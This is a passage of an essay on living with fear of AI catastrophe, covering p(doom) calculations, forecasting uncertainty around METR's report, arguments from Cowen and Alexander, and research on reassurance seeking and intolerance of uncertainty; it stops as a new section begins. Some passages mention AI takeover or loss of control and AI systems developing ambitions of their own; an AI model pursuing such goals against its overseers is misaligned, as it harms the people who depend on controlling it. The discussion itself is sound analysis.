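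| Weight | AGI by 2030 | Catastrophe if it arrives | Weight × both chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% | 9.6% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 40% | 7.2% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 10% | 0.75% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 10% | 0.1% |

The total is about 18%. Pairing the highest risk estimates with the longest timelines instead gives about 7%. So the same six probabilities and weights can produce anything from about 7% to 18%, depending on which risk estimates are paired with which timelines.

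News can also change the result without making it certain. If this person raised the weight on the shortest timeline from 0.5 to 0.8 because of METR's report, and cut the others to 0.15 and 0.05, the chance of AGI by 2030 would rise to 52%. The independent estimate would rise from 13% to 17%.

A 13% chance of catastrophe, about one in eight, is still alarming. The exercise corrects the belief that disaster is certain, but it does not show that anyone is safe. The 13% also leaves out AI built after 2030, so it is not this person's overall p(doom). If they are certain AGI will arrive eventually and think the 33% applies whenever it does, their overall figure is 33%.

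If someone thinks there is a 90% chance of AGI by 2030 and an 80% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, they put the chance of both at 72%, and an honest reminder has to include that figure.

### Why the estimates are uncertain

The fourth step is to note what the ranges depend on. It helps to separate uncertainty within a model, uncertainty about which model is right, and disagreement among experts. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress involves all three.

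According to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval describes uncertainty within a model, which is how far off the estimate could be because the scores are noisy, assuming METR analysed them correctly.

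The interval can't account for the possibility that a different analysis would be better. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that hardly anything has changed, while 2.9 would mean that the company makes almost three years of progress in one year.

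The AI Futures Project learned how misleading a single model can be. In August, it used three methods to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, based on AI's effect on programmers' productivity, company revenue, and the length of tasks that AI could complete. The dates were so similar that Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. But all three methods fed into the same larger model, so they could share its mistakes. Less than three months later, METR's report implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

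Two of the forecasters had tried to allow for such mistakes. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he lowered these to 60% and 80%. Lifland also moved his dates later. He had done the same with an earlier model, and that turned out to be a good decision. This time, if METR is right, the model's mistake had made its dates too late. Unknown errors are a reason to widen a range at both ends, and a worried person who only adds years is using uncertainty for comfort instead of describing it.

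Experts can disagree even when they use the same model. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland explained that he and Kokotajlo chose different values for how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the ability to pick promising ideas. Kokotajlo's median was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Changing only that number in Kokotajlo's version lengthened the time from an automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Lifland said that much of their remaining disagreement about when an automated coder would arrive came from intuition.

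Experts may also have different evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check which interpretation is best.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across the institute's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. A person who adopts a favourite expert's range will therefore miss much of the uncertainty. In the worked example, the 60% represents uncertainty within one view, and the weights represent uncertainty about which view to trust.

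### Writing the reminder

"Nobody knows" is true but too vague to correct anything, and "it will probably be fine" claims too much. The person in the example could write:

> As of November 2026, I think there is a 13% to 18% chance of a catastrophe from AI built by 2030. That is terrible, but it means this particular catastrophe probably won't happen.

The sentence needs the words "built by 2030" because without them it would be a claim about all future AI. A second line can say what would change the range, such as "It would go up if METR's findings held at other companies, and down if AI kept struggling with long tasks in real work." Someone who distrusts their own percentages could write, "I don't know whether AGI will exist by 2030, and informed people disagree widely about whether AGI built by then would cause a catastrophe."

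The date at the start matters because reminders become outdated. In 2022, *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* reassured readers that even people with the shortest timelines measured them in years, and that nobody expected AGI that year. That was reasonable then, but by November 2026 Lifland was talking about losing control within months. A reply to the same post argued that Yudkowsky deserved little more deference than experts such as Christiano, who now warns of a possible takeover within a year. Spreading one's trust over several people is still sensible, but their views can change, and how much to trust each of them may have to change too.

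The sum doesn't need redoing after every headline, and redoing it that often can become a way of worrying. The AI Futures Project aims to update its forecasts about once a quarter, and few people need to update theirs more often than professional forecasters do. Between updates, a worried person can reread the sentence instead of reviewing the evidence again, which Greenberg called unhelpful in his 80,000 Hours interview.

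## Checking that uncertainty is not mistaken for safety

Someone who rereads a reminder every week that AI risk is uncertain can go from thinking "I don't know that this will kill us" to believing "this won't kill us" after a few months, even though nothing has lowered the risk. They may not notice the change because it is pleasant.

Most of the sources on this problem are arguments, and a few are personal accounts. An argument can show whether one thought follows from another, but not whether thinking it makes anyone feel better.

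### What follows from not knowing

The reasoning behind the reminder goes like this:

1. Estimates of when AGI will arrive, and of whether it will kill us, are uncertain.
2. So doom is not certain.
3. So I need not feel or act as if it were.

Informed people disagree so much that no one can seriously dispute the first line. The second follows if the person gives some weight to views on which humanity survives, but it is a weak claim. Someone who gives equal weight to a 90% and a 98% chance of catastrophe is uncertain, but their overall estimate is still 94%.

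The third line is a practical rule. Emptying a savings account might make sense for someone who is certain to die by 2030, but someone who puts the chance at 13% has to reconsider what makes sense. They may still decide to do something drastic.

A person can accept all three lines whether their p(doom) is 2% or 90%. "It will probably be fine" is true on the lower estimate and false on the higher one, so it can't follow from those lines. The person in the earlier worked example could write that a catastrophe from AI built by 2030 probably won't happen, but only because they had estimated the chance at 13% to 18%.

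### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on the blog Marginal Revolution in March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued for what he called "radical agnosticism" about AI. He pointed out that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea what they would lead to. He thought that nobody can foresee the results of AI either, so every specific scenario is unlikely. He called extinction "a distant possibility", like every other future, and didn't think that being one of many such possibilities made it very impressive. He also thought that people argue themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe destruction than to see how everything might hold together.

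Cowen supported work on alignment, had funded some of it, and wasn't telling people to ignore the danger. He anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely, and answered that nobody has the option of staying where they are. He argued that the old stability is ending anyway, so people should at least get the benefits of AI, which include help with other existential risks.

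In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes the fallacy of reasoning that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He asks readers to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what it was going to do, but that would be no reason to stop worrying.

Alexander then tried to find a stronger version of Cowen's argument. One version is that people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began and none has killed everyone, so the risk from a new one should be close to 0%. But Alexander says that a more intelligent human species has wiped out a less intelligent one about a dozen times, which suggests a risk close to 100%. Uncertainty about AI doesn't show which comparison is better, so choosing either one requires a further argument.

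Another version is to count outcomes. If extinction is one of 100 things that might happen, its chance looks like 1%, but anyone could halve that by thinking up another 100 harmless outcomes. The last version is to assume that anything unproven has no chance of being true. Alexander compares this to doctors early in the covid pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

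This is a little unfair to Cowen. Alexander leaves out the plane, and Cowen's case for going ahead rests partly on the lack of a safer alternative. But that case is about what a society should do, and a worried person isn't deciding whether the world builds AI. They are more likely to take comfort from the claim that all the possibilities are distant, and Alexander is right to reject that. Many different scenarios could end in extinction. If there were 20, each with a 1% chance, and no two could happen together, the chance of extinction would be 20% even though each was unlikely.

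In an interview for the magazine *The Point*, Tyler Cowen said he had never been convinced that AI would rise up and destroy the world. Someone can be unconvinced of this and still think there is a 20% chance it will happen.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance, has a problem too. It would give 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little", so three incompatible outcomes would add up to 150%. Ignorance alone therefore can't justify a frightening estimate or a comforting one. Alexander doesn't use the rule to estimate the danger from AI, which he put at 33% after a lot of thought and at 20% in his 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten.

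### Humility in both directions

People often bring up humility to calm a pessimist down, but it should also make optimists more worried. Take someone whose own estimate of extinction risk is 2%. They admit that other informed people, who average 30%, might be right, and give that view a weight of one-fifth. Their new estimate is:

(0.8 × 2%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 7.6%

Giving weight to other people's views has nearly quadrupled the estimate. A pessimist at 90% who gives the same weight to people whose estimates average 2% comes down to about 72%, and so still expects the worst outcome.

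Deferring to others in this way can give them a reason to exaggerate. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who ends up near 5% after discounting the estimates of more worried people, noticed that those people can give higher numbers if they expect this.

Humility is also easy to apply in only one direction. Another forum writer assigned probabilities to 11 common claims about AI risk and calculated a p(doom) of about 37.5%. That seemed far too high to them, so they adjusted it for various biases and for factors the calculation had left out, and arrived at 3.38%. The adjustments may all have been justified, but the writer might not have looked as hard for mistakes if the calculation had given 3%. About a year later, their estimate was 17.42%.

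Uncertainty can also make people too worried. The forum user bgarfinkel observed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. When they first hear of a new danger, they might reasonably give it a 10% chance of threatening human survival. If research then settled the question, the answer would be reassuring nine times out of ten. A danger that nobody can analyse stays at 10%, so it may look worse than the others only because it is vague. That research would probably bring good news is a reason for some hope, but the 10% already accounts for it, so lowering the estimate for that reason would count it twice.

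### What uncertainty offers someone at 90%

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenberg said that anyone certain of doom is overconfident, and that anyone who isn't certain has some hope and something to act on. He added that people don't need a high probability of success to feel hope. This helps someone who has slid from thinking doom is 90% likely to thinking it is certain. But someone who still thinks it is 90% likely has no such overconfidence to correct, and repeating that the future is uncertain may not lower their estimate much.

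*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* argues that uncertainty is reassuring only when things tend to go well by default. Modern aviation is so safe that a disaster usually takes several failures at once, whereas a new computer program usually fails on its first run, and fixing one bug only reveals the next. Not knowing the details is no great worry if building AGI safely is like flying an airliner, but if it is like running untested code, most surprises will be bad. A security engineer who believes that a company's software is insecure won't be reassured to hear that their own understanding of it is incomplete.

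The post also sketches how someone might arrive at a 90% chance of extinction. Nearly every future they can imagine ends in extinction, so they start at 99%. They admit that their picture is probably wrong somewhere, but think most mistakes would make things worse. Some surprises could help, such as strict regulation that delays AGI by ten years or unexpectedly fast progress in alignment, and together these might lower the estimate by nine points. This person has already allowed for uncertainty, so telling them they might be wrong adds nothing new. A critic in the comments replied that people only expect failure by default if they have already accepted that an accident would produce a superintelligence with random goals, which is what optimists dispute.

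Someone at 90% could use a specific reason to think that the other 10% is real. One essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that luck could be enough. Its author puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the AI safety field hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries.

The argument begins with AI of roughly human ability, which might be easy to align. A model that has learned from huge amounts of human writing may already have a concept like "do what my supervisor is hoping I'll do", and a little more training might get it to act on that concept. Companies could also take fairly simple precautions, such as training some AIs to point out dangers in others. If well-behaved AIs greatly outnumbered dangerous ones, people could use the well-behaved ones to do alignment research, show governments that the danger is real, and monitor other systems. The author expects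 all of this to be done badly but thinks it could still help, just as a bed net with gaping holes can still protect someone from malaria.

Critics object that AI might quickly become far more powerful than its supervisors, that it may be hard to build human-level AI without giving it ambitions of its own, or that a few dangerous AIs could cause a catastrophe even if safe ones outnumbered them. The author thinks each is less than 50% likely. But if each had a 40% chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one was true would be 78%. The author was also encouraged that the best models of the time were trained with very little reinforcement learning (training by reward), but guessed that this would change. It has, so that part of the argument is weaker now.

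The author says all this is meant to show that small improvements can still change the outcome, not to make anyone relax. This can be true even when p(doom) is very high. Rodriguez divided possible worlds into those that are doomed regardless, those that are safe regardless, and those where effort matters. If these make up 40%, 5% and 55% of worlds, and 50 of those 55 percentage points are currently heading for disaster, p(doom) is 90%, but effort still matters in more than half of all worlds.

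### Acting as if things will be OK

In *You will be OK*, Boaz, a professor who works on alignment at an AI company, offers another way to live with a p(doom) of X, which is to focus on the other 1 − X if the danger is beyond your control. Americans and Russians lived this way under the threat of nuclear war. When people have some control over a danger, as with road accidents, he thinks they should take sensible precautions and then stop thinking about it. He gives much the same advice to people whose job is to reduce AI risk, because constant worry is bad for them and their work.

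So many readers objected to the title that Boaz added an explanation on 1 January 2026. He was predicting that AI will most likely improve life enormously for the vast majority of people. He was also proposing a working hypothesis, that people should live from day to day as if they will be OK, although they may not be. Someone who puts the risk at 90% can adopt the working hypothesis without believing the prediction.

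One reader replied that a danger doesn't have to be more likely than not to deserve attention. People avoid smoking because of lung cancer, even though most smokers probably won't die of it, and this reader would only ignore risks well below 1%. Boaz answered that he had said much the same about seat belts, and the two seem to agree that whether a danger deserves attention depends on what a person can do about it. People who work on AI safety have at least a little influence over the danger from AI, so they can't simply put it out of their minds, though they can stop thinking about it when they go home.

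Another reader distrusted optimism from anyone at an AI lab, since such jobs attract optimists. Someone replied that this makes it more notable that many people at the labs, including Boaz, are deeply concerned.

The most forceful reply came from someone at MIRI, who wrote that "the uncertainty is not a comfort; it's the heart of the problem." They were thinking of young people choosing a career while experts disagree about whether AI will automate a few jobs or nearly all of them. Few young people can afford to prepare for every possibility, and they can't fall back on art or family life because AI may change those too. Boaz had taken the fear to be mainly about extinction, and later agreed that he had addressed only part of it. Reminding someone that nobody knows what will happen may therefore calm them when they feel certain to die, but alarm them when they are worried about paying the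 rent.

### Why feelings lag behind estimates

Many people who weren't worried about AI become much more worried after trying an impressive new model. Joe Carlsmith noticed this pattern, including in himself, around the release of GPT-4. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he argues that this jump in worry is often a mistake, because people could have predicted that AI would improve.

An estimate should already include whatever a person expects to learn later, which limits the chance of a large rise. If they put the risk at 1% today and think there is a chance *q* that they will later put it at 10%, then 1% must be at least *q* × 10%, so *q* can't be more than 10%. Likewise, the chance that an estimate will ever double can't be more than 50%. Someone who says 1% but suspects they will be frightened enough by the next few models to say 10% should raise their estimate now.

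By this rule, the forum writer whose estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% should have given that rise at most a 19% chance beforehand. The writer may have found surprising evidence, but such rises also tend to happen when the earlier estimate was too low.

A person's risk estimate can be likely to rise a little even if they have made no mistake. If there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives by then, the risk from AGI built by 2040 is 8%. The person's estimate of that risk will probably rise to 10%, because AGI will probably arrive by then. There is also a 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive and the estimate falls to zero, so the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 8%.

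Carlsmith thinks larger jumps often happen because feelings lag behind beliefs. For years he took the danger seriously but couldn't picture it, and he treated his calm as a hint that the argument might be wrong. He now gives that calm less weight. He points out that everybody knows they will die, but many don't feel it until a doctor shows them the scans. He once read a paper about 25 AI characters living in a world like the computer game The Sims, and felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself, though a year earlier he would have confidently predicted that somebody would build such a thing.

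A person who feels calm after rereading a reminder that AI timelines are uncertain hasn't learned that they are safe. Feeling sick at a product launch may not mean they have learned anything either, since the new model may do roughly what they assumed in their estimate. Noah Smith writes in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he has become much more worried about catastrophic risk than he was three years earlier. He may have learned something new, or he may have started to feel what he already had reason to believe. It is hard to tell which without knowing how much progress he expected.

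### Choosing a reminder that will last

One LessWrong user stayed fairly calm for several years with the help of various reasons to think that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would never scale up to superintelligence. They describe these reasons as barely conscious coping mechanisms. Then, within a few weeks, the reasons stopped convincing what they call their emotional brain. They had nightmares, kept ruminating, and began to feel that they might be dead in less than five years. They also feared that the anxiety would grow as AI improved.

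Their belief about language models may have been reasonable when they adopted it, but it was a fragile comfort because every impressive new model was evidence against it. A reminder will last longer if it rests on a claim that the next model won't overturn, such as "My estimate already assumes that AI will keep improving quickly," rather than one that might be false within months, such as "AI still can't do my job."

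The claim also has to be true for the person using it. Somebody in the same discussion took comfort in thinking that everyone is more likely to die of other causes than of AI over the next five years. A 30-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 1% chance or less of dying from other causes in that time, so this is false for anyone in that group who puts the five-year risk of dying because of AI at 5%.

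It helps to write down which developments would not change the estimate, as well as which would. Someone who expects next year's models to handle tasks twice as long can record that now, and then doesn't need to revise the estimate when it happens.

A comforting estimate can go unexamined for years, so it also needs a review date. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in mid-2025, proposes one for people who may be too alarmed. Its author suspected that the AI safety community was caught in a fear that always seems to be rising, and asked it to reconsider its focus on doom if the situation still felt much the same in January 2028. They compared this to a stop-loss order, which automatically sells a share if its price falls to a set level.

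The first reply objected that 2028 was too early. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so they would learn little from reaching January 2028 without an obvious crisis. Suppose someone is evenly split between a view that gives a 20% chance of such a crisis by then and a view that gives no chance of one. If no crisis comes, their confidence in the more alarming view should fall only from 50% to 44%. Quiet years can also mislead people. Someone who takes 100 mg of an untested drug, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and feels fine each time may decide that the people warning them are frauds, and die after taking 1,000 mg.

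A review date is more useful if competing forecasts disagree about what will have happened by then. For example, someone whose reminder assumes that AI won't surpass the best human researchers at AI companies before 2028 could choose January 2028. If AI still hasn't surpassed them, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, any forecast that it would happen in 2027 will have failed a clear test. But if it has happened, the person will have to rewrite the reminder, even if the new version is less comforting.

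## When reminders and news checking keep the worry going

An accurate, up-to-date reminder of uncertainty can still make someone feel worse. For some people, like the therapist's client Bella, the frightening part is that nobody knows what will happen. Others feel better for ten minutes and then need to read it again.

Most of the evidence on this comes from people with anxiety disorders or a history of cancer, and from volunteers in experiments. None of these studies set out to recruit people who were afraid of AI. A forum post and Greenberg's opinions are closer to the subject, but they can't show what works.

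### Looking for "most experts believe"

*An appeal to people who are smarter than me* is by a woman who wrote content for a living. She began to worry in 2023, when she tried ChatGPT and thought it might take her job. Her company promised to keep humans in charge "for now", which didn't comfort her much, so she tried to learn all she could. She came across an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a prominent AI researcher who was leaving Google, and began to wonder whether AI would kill her. She then looked for someone less bleak and found a podcast with Yudkowsky.

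She then spent about a month looking for a calmer consensus, scanning articles for hours in the hope of reading that a minority of researchers feared the worst but "most experts believe" something milder. She never found those words, but she did find some fairly reassuring numbers. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was around 5%, and superforecasters had put it below 1%. She kept searching because she could always find a seasoned expert who was convinced that everyone would die within a few years. She wrote that it was like having diagnoses from about 30 different doctors.

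More reading couldn't have settled the matter, because the experts disagree. Even if she had found the sentence she wanted in one article, the next could have contradicted it. She described herself as prone to existential anxiety and to fixating on things, so other people might read the same articles and move on. One person who replied had gone through something similar and said it was over in a week.

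### Relief that doesn't last

Clinicians would probably recognise this as reassurance seeking. *When COVID-19 strikes mental health*, a study of a questionnaire on the subject in Peru, quotes a definition of it as repeatedly asking others for information about safety despite already having received it. With AI, the cycle might go like this:

1. Something sets it off, such as a headline about a new model or a stray thought about 2030.
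2. The person becomes anxious and wants to know whether they are going to die.
3. They look up a forecast, ask a friend, or reread their reminder.
4. They feel better for a short time.
5. They begin to doubt the answer. The forecaster may be biased, or the article may be out of date, so they check again.

The relief keeps the cycle going. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* explains that when reassurance reduces someone's anxiety, they become more likely to seek it again. Many people then doubt whether the reassurance was good or sincere, and ask for more. In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, patients with either condition described seeking reassurance as hard to resist, time-consuming and disruptive.

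Greenberg told 80,000 Hours about a friend who is extremely afraid of flying even though he flies regularly. People usually become less afraid of something by facing it, but this friend checks the weather reports constantly and flies only if the weather is perfect. If it's doubtful, he cancels or finds another way to travel. From each safe landing he learns only that flying is safe for someone who keeps checking and waits for perfect weather. To learn that it's safe without these precautions, he would have to fly on an ordinary cloudy day without looking at the forecast.

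Someone who reads every post about AI can make the same mistake and conclude that they got through the day because they kept watch. Greenberg says people can mistake this habit for a healthy way of facing their fear, as if enough frightening news would harden them. He guesses that at least 97% of the time, checking the news only reminds a person of a danger they already knew about. If that's right, someone who checks 30 times a day learns of about one new danger at most, and a single daily summary would probably have included it.

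### When not knowing is the fear

Some people find uncertainty threatening regardless of how likely a bad outcome is. In 1998, the psychologist Michel Dugas and colleagues built a model of chronic worry around this tendency, which is called intolerance of uncertainty. *Worry and intolerance of uncertainty* (Wilson, 2025) describes the beliefs behind it, for example that uncertainty makes a person vulnerable or unable to act.

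In the model, an uncertain situation prompts a "what if?" question. A person who can't bear the uncertainty tries to reduce it by thinking through every possible outcome. This feels like preparation, but it produces more questions. "What if AGI comes by 2028?" becomes "What if my daughter never finishes school?" and then "What if I should be spending this year with her instead of working?" Dugas and colleagues thought three other things helped keep people worrying: believing that worry is useful, seeing any problem as a threat, and pushing distressing thoughts or images away.

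For someone like this, "informed people disagree by decades" answers none of the questions and confirms that nobody else can answer them either.

Two meta-analyses that Wilson cites found a correlation of 0.57 between intolerance of uncertainty and excessive worry. That is a fairly strong link, with each accounting for about a third of the variation in the other, but it doesn't show which causes which. *Intolerance of Uncertainty* describes an experiment that helps with this question. The experimenters gave volunteers $20 to play computerised roulette and told them that their winnings would go to a charity (an invented one) only if they finished with at least $20. They randomly assigned the volunteers to conditions meant to increase or decrease uncertainty. According to Wilson, people in more uncertain conditions worry more in experiments of this kind. However, the stakes in the roulette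 experiment were small and short-lived.

Other parts of the model have less support. When Wilson tested it on adults with generalised anxiety disorder, neither the belief that worry is useful nor the avoidance of distressing thoughts helped explain the link between intolerance of uncertainty and worry.

In a rival model, uncertainty sets off this reaction only when a person also sees a serious threat, judged by how likely it is, how bad it would be, and whether they could cope. If so, a reminder that moves someone from feeling certain of doom to thinking it 15% likely should help a little, because it lowers the perceived likelihood. But it wouldn't change how bad extinction would be, or whether they think they could cope with the fear.

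### Weighing the evidence again

Greenberg accepts that weighing the evidence helps with some fears. For example, someone whose friend hasn't texted back might fear that the friend no longer likes them. They list the evidence for and against, realise that they jumped to a conclusion, and feel better. He objects only that people who worry about extinction have usually done this already.

Some uncertainty reminders are more likely than others to keep the worry going. Recalling an estimate they made while calm gives a person nothing new to weigh. Recalling that experts disagree is riskier, because the person can spend the rest of the night trying to work out which experts are right. Neither reminder will help much if the person already remembers that their estimate is, say, 15% and is terrified by a risk of that size.

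One commenter replying to *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* took the 30 diagnoses as a hint that people are deeply confused about AI, so nobody should be too confident of doom or of safety. This reminder is accurate, but the writer had already said that she didn't know how to cope with not knowing which world she was in. The commenter also suggested that she make her own guesses about narrow questions, such as whether the law will require safety tests for new models. This had helped them after the invasion of Ukraine, when they too were reading everything they could. Making such guesses might give an anxious reader some focus, or a longer list of things to check. The writer later said the replies had helped her think, but she didn't say whether she had stopped searching.

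### What the treatment trials found

Treatment for intolerance of uncertainty involves more than telling patients that the future is unknown. Veeva's trial record *A Single Component CBT for GAD* describes behavioural experiments, in which the patient picks a specific thought, such as "uncertainty makes me unable to act", and designs a way to test it. They write down what they expect to happen, carry out the test, and compare the result with their prediction.

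Dugas and colleagues tested a treatment made up only of such experiments in *Behavioral Experiments for Intolerance of Uncertainty* (2022). They randomly assigned 60 adults with generalised anxiety disorder to 12 weekly one-hour sessions or to a waiting list. The treated group improved more on every measure, including worry, depression and intolerance of uncertainty. After the waiting group had also been treated, the improvements across all the patients were large, and they lasted or grew over the following year, but by then there was no untreated group for comparison. Comparing the treatment with a waiting list also can't show whether the experiments caused the improvement or whether 12 hours with any good therapist would have helped as much.

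*The impact of psychological treatment on intolerance of uncertainty* (2023) combined 26 studies with 1,199 patients. During treatment, worry fell by 1.32 standard deviations and intolerance of uncertainty by 0.88, where 0.8 or more is usually called large, though some patients would have improved anyway. Comparisons between groups found an effect of 1.35 standard deviations on intolerance of uncertainty. Cognitive behavioural therapy aimed at uncertainty worked better than general cognitive behavioural therapy by the end of treatment, but not by follow-up. Another meta-analysis found no significant effect on intolerance of uncertainty when the comparison group received an active treatment, though it had only four studies.

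Patients may not need to change how they see uncertainty. Metacognitive therapy addresses beliefs about worry, such as the belief that it can't be controlled. *Randomized controlled trial on the effectiveness of metacognitive therapy and intolerance-of-uncertainty therapy* (2012) assigned 126 outpatients to up to 14 sessions of one of the two therapies or to delayed treatment. According to Wilson, metacognitive therapy improved worry, depression, anxiety and even intolerance of uncertainty more than the uncertainty therapy did. It also did better on worry and depression in a pilot trial by af Winklerfelt Hammarberg, Toth-Pal and colleagues (2023), *Intolerance-of-uncertainty therapy versus metacognitive therapy for generalized anxiety disorder*. Wilson suggests that the uncertainty therapy may have done worse because it followed an older version without behavioural experiments.

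These are courses of therapy, and a reminder takes ten seconds. The nearest thing to a reminder in this research is a single online session of 20 to 30 minutes, which Daniels, Hasan and Schweizer (2025), in *A single session online training reduces intolerance of uncertainty*, tested on people aged 18 to 24. It presented uncertainty as something that can be useful and that people can get better at handling, and offered ways to stop repetitive negative thinking. The sample had 259 people:

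| Group | People | How they were assigned | Anxiety after one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on uncertainty | 103 | At random | Down by 0.50 standard deviations |
| General mental health information | 106 | At random | No significant fall |
| No training | 50 | Recruited later, not at random | No significant fall |

The benefit for anxiety had gone by three months. The training group had worse symptoms than the information group throughout, so some of its improvement may have been a drift back towards the average. Daniels and colleagues doubt this, because the people whose intolerance of uncertainty fell also tended to feel better. Most of the participants had never had a mental health diagnosis. It is also hard to tell someone that uncertainty about extinction is useful unless they had thought extinction was certain.

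An uncertainty reminder is also a kind of reappraisal, which means changing a feeling by reinterpreting the situation. *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context* cites a meta-analysis in which reappraisal changed people's feelings by 0.45 standard deviations, compared with groups mostly told to do nothing in particular, and a large study with an effect of 0.39 on negative feelings. The results for stress are weaker. *The efficacy of stress reappraisal interventions on stress responsivity* pooled 36 samples from 14 studies and found an average benefit of 0.15, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.37, so there may have been no benefit. Many of those samples provided measures of bodily responses such as heart rate. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, which covered 68 studies of healthy adults, also found inconsistent effects of reappraisal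 on the body.

So a new interpretation can probably make a bad feeling somewhat milder for a while. These results don't show whether repeating the same sentence still helps the fiftieth time.

### When the danger is real

Greenberg's friend could learn from experience that flying is safe, but ignoring the news for a month can't teach anyone the same about AI, since surviving the month is very weak evidence about the risk. Rodriguez expected listeners to raise this difference. She answered that extinction risks aren't under control, but that following every update doesn't make the reader any safer.

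Even if AI is extremely dangerous, someone worried about it can learn that they are able to go without checking the news, and that checking wasn't protecting anybody. They may also find that a belief like "Not knowing makes me unable to work" is false. Behavioural experiments may therefore suit a realistic fear better than one might expect.

The best evidence on reassurance about a realistic fear comes from people who have had cancer. In *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, Stark, Kiely and colleagues (2004) followed 95 people in remission from breast or testicular cancer. They recorded two appointments with each patient and measured anxiety before the first, straight afterwards, a week later and before the second. Doctors offered some form of reassurance in 97% of the appointments. Anxiety fell after the first appointment but returned to its original level by the second. The size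 of the initial drop was unrelated to how much reassurance the doctor had given, so patients may just have been relieved that the appointment was over.

Among the most anxious patients, anxiety tended to rise by the second appointment if the doctor had made many unprompted reassuring remarks, such as "you look well", and to fall if the doctor had made few. The study was observational, so it can't show that the remarks caused the rise. But even doctors who had examined the patient couldn't provide lasting relief, and a friend who says that AI will probably be fine has no comparable examination to go on.

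Stark and colleagues also point out that asking about symptoms is sensible after a serious illness and becomes a problem only when it turns into a lasting cycle. A policy researcher likewise has good reason to read about a new AI law. (For people whose fear persists because it's reasonable, acceptance-based treatment may be a better fit.)

### Signs that a reminder has become a ritual

Nobody seems to have tested a checklist for this, but the research on reassurance suggests what to look for:

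- The person rereads the reminder several times a day, although nothing has happened that could change it.
- The relief lasts for minutes, and then they need to say it again.
- They can't start work or go to sleep until they have said it in exactly the right words.
- They keep replacing the forecast in it with a more comforting one.
- They ask other people to confirm it.
- They find the answer they were looking for and carry on looking.

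One of these on a bad day means little. Someone who recognises several could try a behavioural experiment: going a few days without the reminder or AI news. On Monday they might write, "If I don't read the reminder or look at AI news until Friday, I'll be too anxious to work," and note how sure they are, perhaps 80%. On Friday they compare this prediction with what they got done. If they worked fairly normally, they have learned that they can work without an answer. If they couldn't work, they have a good reason to see a therapist and a clear example to bring.

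### Leaving the question open

A person can use the reminder once, when they notice that they're treating doom as certain, and then leave the question unanswered. If the thought returns an hour later, they might tell themselves, "I don't know, and I won't find out tonight," and go back to what they were doing even if they're still anxious. If they waited to feel calm first, the phrase would become another way of seeking relief.

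A little evidence supports practising this. Wilson describes a 50-minute online lesson for people who were intolerant of uncertainty. It taught them to notice what they did to feel certain and to do something else instead, such as sending a work email without checking it. Four weeks later, their intolerance had fallen more than that of people who took a lesson about general health. However, the participants weren't patients, and uncertainty about an email is much less serious than uncertainty about extinction.

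Greenberg bases his advice about news on his own experience. He subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day, and on many days he doesn't want to read even that. People who work on AI need to know more, so he suggests they choose a few sources they trust and ignore the rest, including most posts on X. He compares this to a productivity method in which people put every task on one list so they can stop trying to remember them all. Someone who trusts that important news will reach them doesn't have to keep watching for it. The sources shouldn't all be comforting, or the person may start to mistake uncertainty for safety.

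A commenter advised the worried forum writer to set aside a fixed time each day for her research and keep the rest of the day free. Half an hour a day would be a big improvement for someone who spends every free second searching, but it would make things worse for someone who reads only one newsletter a week. Anyone whose job involves responding to emergencies can ask a colleague to phone them if something urgent happens.

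How people use the time this frees up also matters. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenberg said that people often scroll through social media because they need a rest, and end up more stressed. They may then try to replace the scrolling with something more virtuous, such as extra work, which isn't restful either. He recommends looking for something restful that they'll be glad to have done, such as walking the dog or phoning a friend.

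## Choosing work that is enjoyable and plausibly good

Someone who stops spending two hours a day checking forecasts has two hours to fill. The second half of the practice is to use some of that time for work they enjoy that might make AI safer. Nobody seems to have run a trial of choosing work this way. The closest trials tested a treatment for depression. The other evidence comes from surveys of people worried about climate change and from a few people's accounts of their own work on AI safety.

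### How to choose

A person can make a first choice in an hour or so:

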